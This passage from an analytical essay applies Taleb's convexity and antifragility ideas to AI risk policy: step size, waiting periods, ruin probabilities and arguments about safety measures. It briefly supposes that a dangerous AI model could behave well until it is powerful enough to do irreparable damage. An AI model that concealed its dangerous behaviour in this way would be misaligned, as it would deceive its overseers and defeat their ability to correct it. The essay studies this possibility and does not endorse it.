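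De la Chica and colleagues interpret a positive gap as a sign that stress produces structured variation from which a future system could learn. But noise could also produce a positive gap. The judge is deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same scores, but answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the stressors. The second step attributes part of this unrelated variation to stress, inferring more stress from low scores and less from high ones, which widens the spread.

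The effect could be large enough to account for the whole result. Suppose each of the four scores falls in a straight line by half a point over one stressor's full range, with random variation of 0.1 around the line. With the study's penalty, noise alone would create a gap of roughly 0.1, even though there is no curvature. In the study, the formula's typical prediction error was between 0.10 and 0.13.

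The ranking of the five set-ups fits this explanation. Set-ups with larger prediction errors have larger gaps, except that the lowest two, the single model and the debate, are in reverse order, and their gaps differ by only 0.0007. Five cases are too few to show whether the explanation is right, and the published confidence intervals don't help, because resampling noisy scores doesn't remove the noise. A better check would be to run the whole procedure on simulated scores with a known straight-line response and realistic noise, and measure the resulting gap.

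A three-point test on the same systems would show whether quality falls faster as stress rises. The tester would take one stressor, such as contradiction, and set it to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in otherwise identical prompts. If average quality came out at 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45 (invented numbers), the outer two would average 0.60, which is 0.05 below the middle value, so variation in the amount of contradiction would lower average quality. The published averages for clean and stressed prompts can't show this, since a straight line fits any two points. The fitted formula contains squared terms for each stressor, whose values would give some indication of the curvature, but the paper doesn't report them.

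Even then, the test would find curvature in a judge's score rather than in the harm itself. A drop from 0.65 to 0.45 might cost a bank nothing, or it might mean that the bank overlooks a shortage of cash.

### Lost gains and interacting harms

In an earlier use of Taleb's idea, Loi and van der Plas (2020) raise almost the opposite complaint about AI, that it will make too few errors. Their paper, *A blindspot of AI ethics*, cites both *Antifragile* and the paper by Taleb and Douady. They argue that if most organisations follow predictions designed to minimise error, society will lose the failures and accidents from which it sometimes gains. Most new restaurants close, for example, but the trade improves because so many people try opening one.

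Their cases are all hypothetical. A commuter who always takes the route Google Maps recommends never passes the music school that would have led him to his wife. Alexander Fleming follows a research recommendation system and has his bacterial cultures tidied away before he notices the penicillin. Atari's hiring software gives the young Steve Jobs its lowest score ever.

This is an argument about convexity, since a failed experiment loses little and a rare success can gain a lot. Loi and van der Plas don't measure any such curve, and hindsight makes the examples look better than they are, because nobody counts the unpromising applicants whom Atari would have been right to reject. They say they have no objection to AI as such, and that some kinds of machine learning leave more room for exploration.

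Some evidence supports one part of their worry, that everyone will reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of them were wrongly rejected.

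Bales mainly argues for a different kind of disproportion. He suggests that AI may cause several harms at once, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, and that together they could be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. This is mainly because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can lead to unrest, disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and a run of emergencies uses up the people and money needed for the next one, as Covid did in British hospitals.

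That is an interaction between harms, and it doesn't require curvature in any of them. Suppose two harms have sizes x and y, and the total damage is x + y + xy. If both have size 3, each alone would do 3 units of damage, but together they do 15. With y held fixed, the damage rises in a straight line with x, so a three-point test on x alone would show no curvature. A test that moved both together would show it, because at sizes 1, 3 and 5 the damage is 3, 15 and 35, and the outer two average 19, which is more than 15. For the same reason, average damage rises if the two harms tend to occur at the same time, even if neither becomes more common.

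Bales aims only to show that the possibility of such interactions deserves attention, and doesn't estimate how strong they are. He deliberately focuses on the cases that go badly, but acknowledges that harms can also offset one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents others.

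## What the idea implies for AI policy

If harm grows faster than the size of a step, several small steps do less harm than one large step that covers the same distance. Suppose each new AI model does harm equal to the square of its advance over the previous model. One advance of 12 units then does 144 units of harm, while four advances of 3 units do 9 each, or 36 in total.

This saving depends on people finding and containing the errors from each step before the next one begins. If they find none, 12 units of unexamined change have accumulated by the fourth step, and the harm is again 12² = 144. If they catch up only after every second step, the harm is 6² + 6² = 72.

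Taking small steps doesn't reduce the harm from AI if that harm depends on how powerful the latest model is, rather than on how far it has moved beyond what people have tested. Small steps and large ones lead to equally powerful models, just as a person who climbs a ten-metre cliff one metre at a time still ends up ten metres above the ground.

### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal can illustrate the argument about steps, though Amodei may have had other reasons for it.

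A wait gives people time to find errors but doesn't make the step any smaller, so its value depends on how quickly errors come to light. Suppose they surface at a steady rate. If an error takes 45 days to appear on average, 74% will appear during a 60-day wait and 86% during a 90-day wait. If the average is a year, the figures are only 15% and 22%.

Someone also has to act on what is learned during the wait, and 90 days is a short time if fixing a problem requires a new law. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

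The definition of "much stronger" also matters, because a developer might avoid the wait by building a series of models that are each only slightly stronger than the last. This would be an improvement if someone checked each model, but otherwise the small steps would add up to a large, unexamined change with no wait. A rule could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

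### When a compromise is better

The same mathematics applies to a choice between two policies. In his 2020 post *Convex and Concave Dispositions*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, contrasts people who tend to prefer compromise with people who would rather commit to one side. By Jensen's inequality, the halfway policy does at least as well as a coin toss between the extremes does on average if the outcome is concave, and no better if it is convex. Even in the concave case, the compromise can do worse than the better extreme, which matters to anyone who knows which one that is.

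A compromise on the length of a waiting period may be better or worse than a coin toss between a long wait and none. Suppose that finding all the errors is worth 100 units and each day of waiting subtracts half a unit. If each error is equally likely to surface on any day it remains hidden, and takes 45 days on average, then a 90-day wait and a 45-day wait are each worth about 41 units, and no wait is worth nothing. The 45-day compromise is then far better than the coin toss. But if the errors only show up in a test that takes 60 days to finish, the 90-day wait is worth 55 units, while the 45-day wait is the worst of the three options, losing 22.5 units because it ends before the test does.

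### Ruin and repetition

Taleb's best-known policy argument about new technology depends mainly on risks being repeated. In 2014, Taleb and colleagues proposed a precautionary principle for actions suspected of risking severe harm to the public at large. Under this principle, people who want to take such an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues want to use the principle only where harm can spread through a whole system and end in ruin. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local and that people can recover from.

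Their reason is that small chances of ruin accumulate. If each trial independently has a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin within n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 1% chance of ruin per trial becomes a 63% chance over 100 trials. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand chance, which reaches the same 63% after 10,000 trials. Anyone who accepts one such risk as reasonable has no reason to refuse the next, so Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

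This formula has no response curve, so it would hold even if all smaller harms were exactly proportional to the stress. Elsewhere in the paper, Taleb and colleagues do use curvature to explain why a little pollution doesn't call for the principle. But their two main cases depend on whether the harm spreads. A nuclear plant accident can be terrible for one region, and they leave small amounts of nuclear energy to careful risk management. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops even in small amounts, because the crops can breed with wild plants and nobody can then separate the two.

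One weakness of the argument is that ruin becomes certain only if the risk per trial stays constant or falls slowly. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every trial, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% however many trials there are. For AI, a lot therefore depends on whether each generation of models is much safer than the one before.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin. Building powerful AI might lead to human extinction, but so might a future pandemic that powerful AI would have helped to stop. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem for everyday actions by treating some risks as practically zero, but people who disagree about AI disagree about which risks are small enough to treat that way.

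### One release or the whole series?

Kate Vredenburgh (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers a precautionary principle for AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*. She uses a general version of the principle and doesn't cite Taleb. She argues that applying it gives different results depending on how many decisions people consider together. The principle is likely to favour releasing a single new system, which adds very little risk and may do a lot of good, but all the releases together may be dangerous enough to call for caution.

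With a 1% risk per release and a limit of 5%, for example, each release is well under the limit, but the cumulative risk passes it at the sixth release. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they have with climate change. Taleb's argument about repetition in effect supports the wide view, but it gives no way to decide how wide, and over a long enough series, any constant risk per release adds up to a cumulative risk above any limit below 100%.

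Vredenburgh also warns about risks that build up without visible failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had been running down their cash reserves for decades. The system kept absorbing shocks until the reserves fell too low, so its earlier record was not evidence that it was safe. She suggests developing ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI, modeled on the stress tests that central banks now use.

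Taleb and colleagues also warn that adding an intervention to prevent ruin can create new systemic risks, and they prefer to remove the source of the threat or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. For AI, this would favour keeping systems separate over having one AI supervise all the others, particularly if their errors are correlated.

Taleb's reported remarks about AI in October 2026 concerned investment. According to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an interview with Bloomberg Television, he criticised "naive investors" who buy shares in any company that develops AI, since the pioneers of a technology rarely make the profits. A Chinese report, 金融界's *“黑天鹅之父”塔勒布* (2026), adds that he compared the AI boom to the early internet bubble and considered the risk of extreme market losses higher than ever. He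 doesn't discuss human extinction in either report, so it is unclear from them whether he would apply the 2014 principle to AI.

### The case for trial and error

The opposite view is that societies become safer by trying things, failing and correcting their mistakes. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should allow new technologies by default unless someone can show they will do serious harm, and he has since argued for the same approach to AI. Much of his argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who made a similar case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), before Taleb coined "antifragile".

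In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. If many applications rely on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all. Their argument rests on diversity and recovery, and it doesn't depend on harm growing faster than the shock that causes it.

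Taleb and colleagues partly agree. They write that progress has always come from tinkering in which mistakes stay bounded, and that only local failures provide information for improvement. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI failures will stay small, separate and recoverable.

The case for permitting AI by default varies from one use to another. If a chatbot gives one person bad tax advice, the harm is small and the developer can correct the model. If thousands of hospitals use the same faulty model, they may all make the same mistake in the same week. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Permission by default seems reasonable for the tax chatbot but much harder to defend for a dangerous model that can't be withdrawn.

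Trial and error also needs failures that people notice in time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI accident could win public support for a ban on dangerous AI research. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work, because companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, and a near-catastrophe might come too late. A useful accident might also never happen, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough to do irreparable damage. Sterri and Skjelbred also question whether it is right to let people be seriously harmed for a benefit that may never arrive.

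### Controlled stress after deployment

Causing small failures on purpose is one way to learn from failure without a disaster. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, propose that developers keep exposing AI systems to rare and hostile situations after deployment, and use what they learn to improve the systems. Jin and Lee want most of this testing to happen in simulations or on a small scale, in addition to ordinary safeguards.

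They take the word "antifragile" from Taleb but define it differently. Let Δ(t) be the gap at time t between the results of the best possible strategy and those of the strategy the system actually follows. Jin and Lee average this gap over all T periods so far:

R(T) = (1/T) · [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)].

A system is antifragile if R(T) falls over time and fragile if it rises. This definition concerns whether a system improves over time, whereas Taleb and Douady study how variation changes the distribution of outcomes.

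A system can meet one definition and fail the other. Suppose the harm from a stress of size s is s² this year, half of that next year, and a quarter of it the year after. The system is improving quickly, but its response is still concave every year, so variation in stress still hurts it.

The definition doesn't mention stress either. A system that improves in a calm environment because its developers keep giving it more data would count as antifragile. To show that stress helped, the developers would have to compare the system with an unstressed copy. An average can also hide a recent decline. If the gap over four periods is 10, 2, 3 and 4, it doubles from the second period to the fourth, but the running average keeps falling, from 10 to 6, 5 and 4.75.

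Jin and Lee's mathematics doesn't establish their claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable. They cite a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two time steps, one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that leads to disaster. The theorem doesn't show that every AI system will make such a mistake. Their practical advice doesn't depend on inevitability, though. They acknowledge that reliably shrinking the gap is an unsolved problem where catastrophes are rare and attackers adapt quickly.

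### Could safety measures make things worse?

All these policies are based on the assumption that preventing failures is good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that preventing them may only delay failure until AI is more powerful. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling, so it would be kinder to refuse.

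The argument has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

This is not an argument against sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because those measures don't make scalpels or burglars more dangerous.

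The main argument requires harm to rise with an AI's power, but it doesn't require harm to rise at an increasing rate, and such a curve can undermine the argument. Suppose harm is the square of the AI's power when it fails. Without a safety measure, the AI is equally likely to fail at power 2 or power 8, so its expected power is 5 and the expected harm is 34. With the measure, it always fails at power 5.5, and the harm is 30.25. The measure raises expected power but lowers expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming, in a footnote, that ranking actions by expected height also ranks them by expected badness.

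They do use curvature when they discuss mitigation (measures that limit the damage of a failure). Mitigation might make some failures come much earlier and others much later. If damage rises faster and faster with time, the later failures add more harm than the earlier ones avoid. This is Jensen's inequality, though they don't mention Taleb. They offer no evidence that mitigation spreads failures out, and it might equally well bring them closer together.

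The argument also weakens if the damage has a limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept that once a fall is fatal, extra height makes it no worse. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, delaying a failure that would already cause extinction does no further harm and gives everyone more years to live. They reply that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by torturing people forever.

Cappelen and colleagues defend the premise that failure is certain, which many people will reject. They argue that every safety system depends on fallible people, rules and devices, so its reliability is limited. The mathematics of ruin then applies, because even a small remaining risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe can't fall below 0.1% per model, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 63% over 1,000 models. But Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate the lowest achievable risk,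 and society could stop building stronger models long before the thousandth.

Another objection is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They reply that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the attacks in this example, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They rely here on people learning from an early disaster, but elsewhere in the paper they doubt that such learning could keep up with AI.

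A commenter on *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objects that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause, which doesn't fit the third premise because it stops the climb. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they mention a ban on some AI research as one possible consequence of their argument.

They also accept that some measures, such as handles fixed to the rock face, both prevent falls and soften them, and could be worth having even if the climber gets higher. On this view, the value of a waiting period like Amodei's depends on how developers use it. The wait is like the chalk if they only fix enough errors to move on to a more capable model, but more like the handles if they also limit the damage that model could do when it fails.
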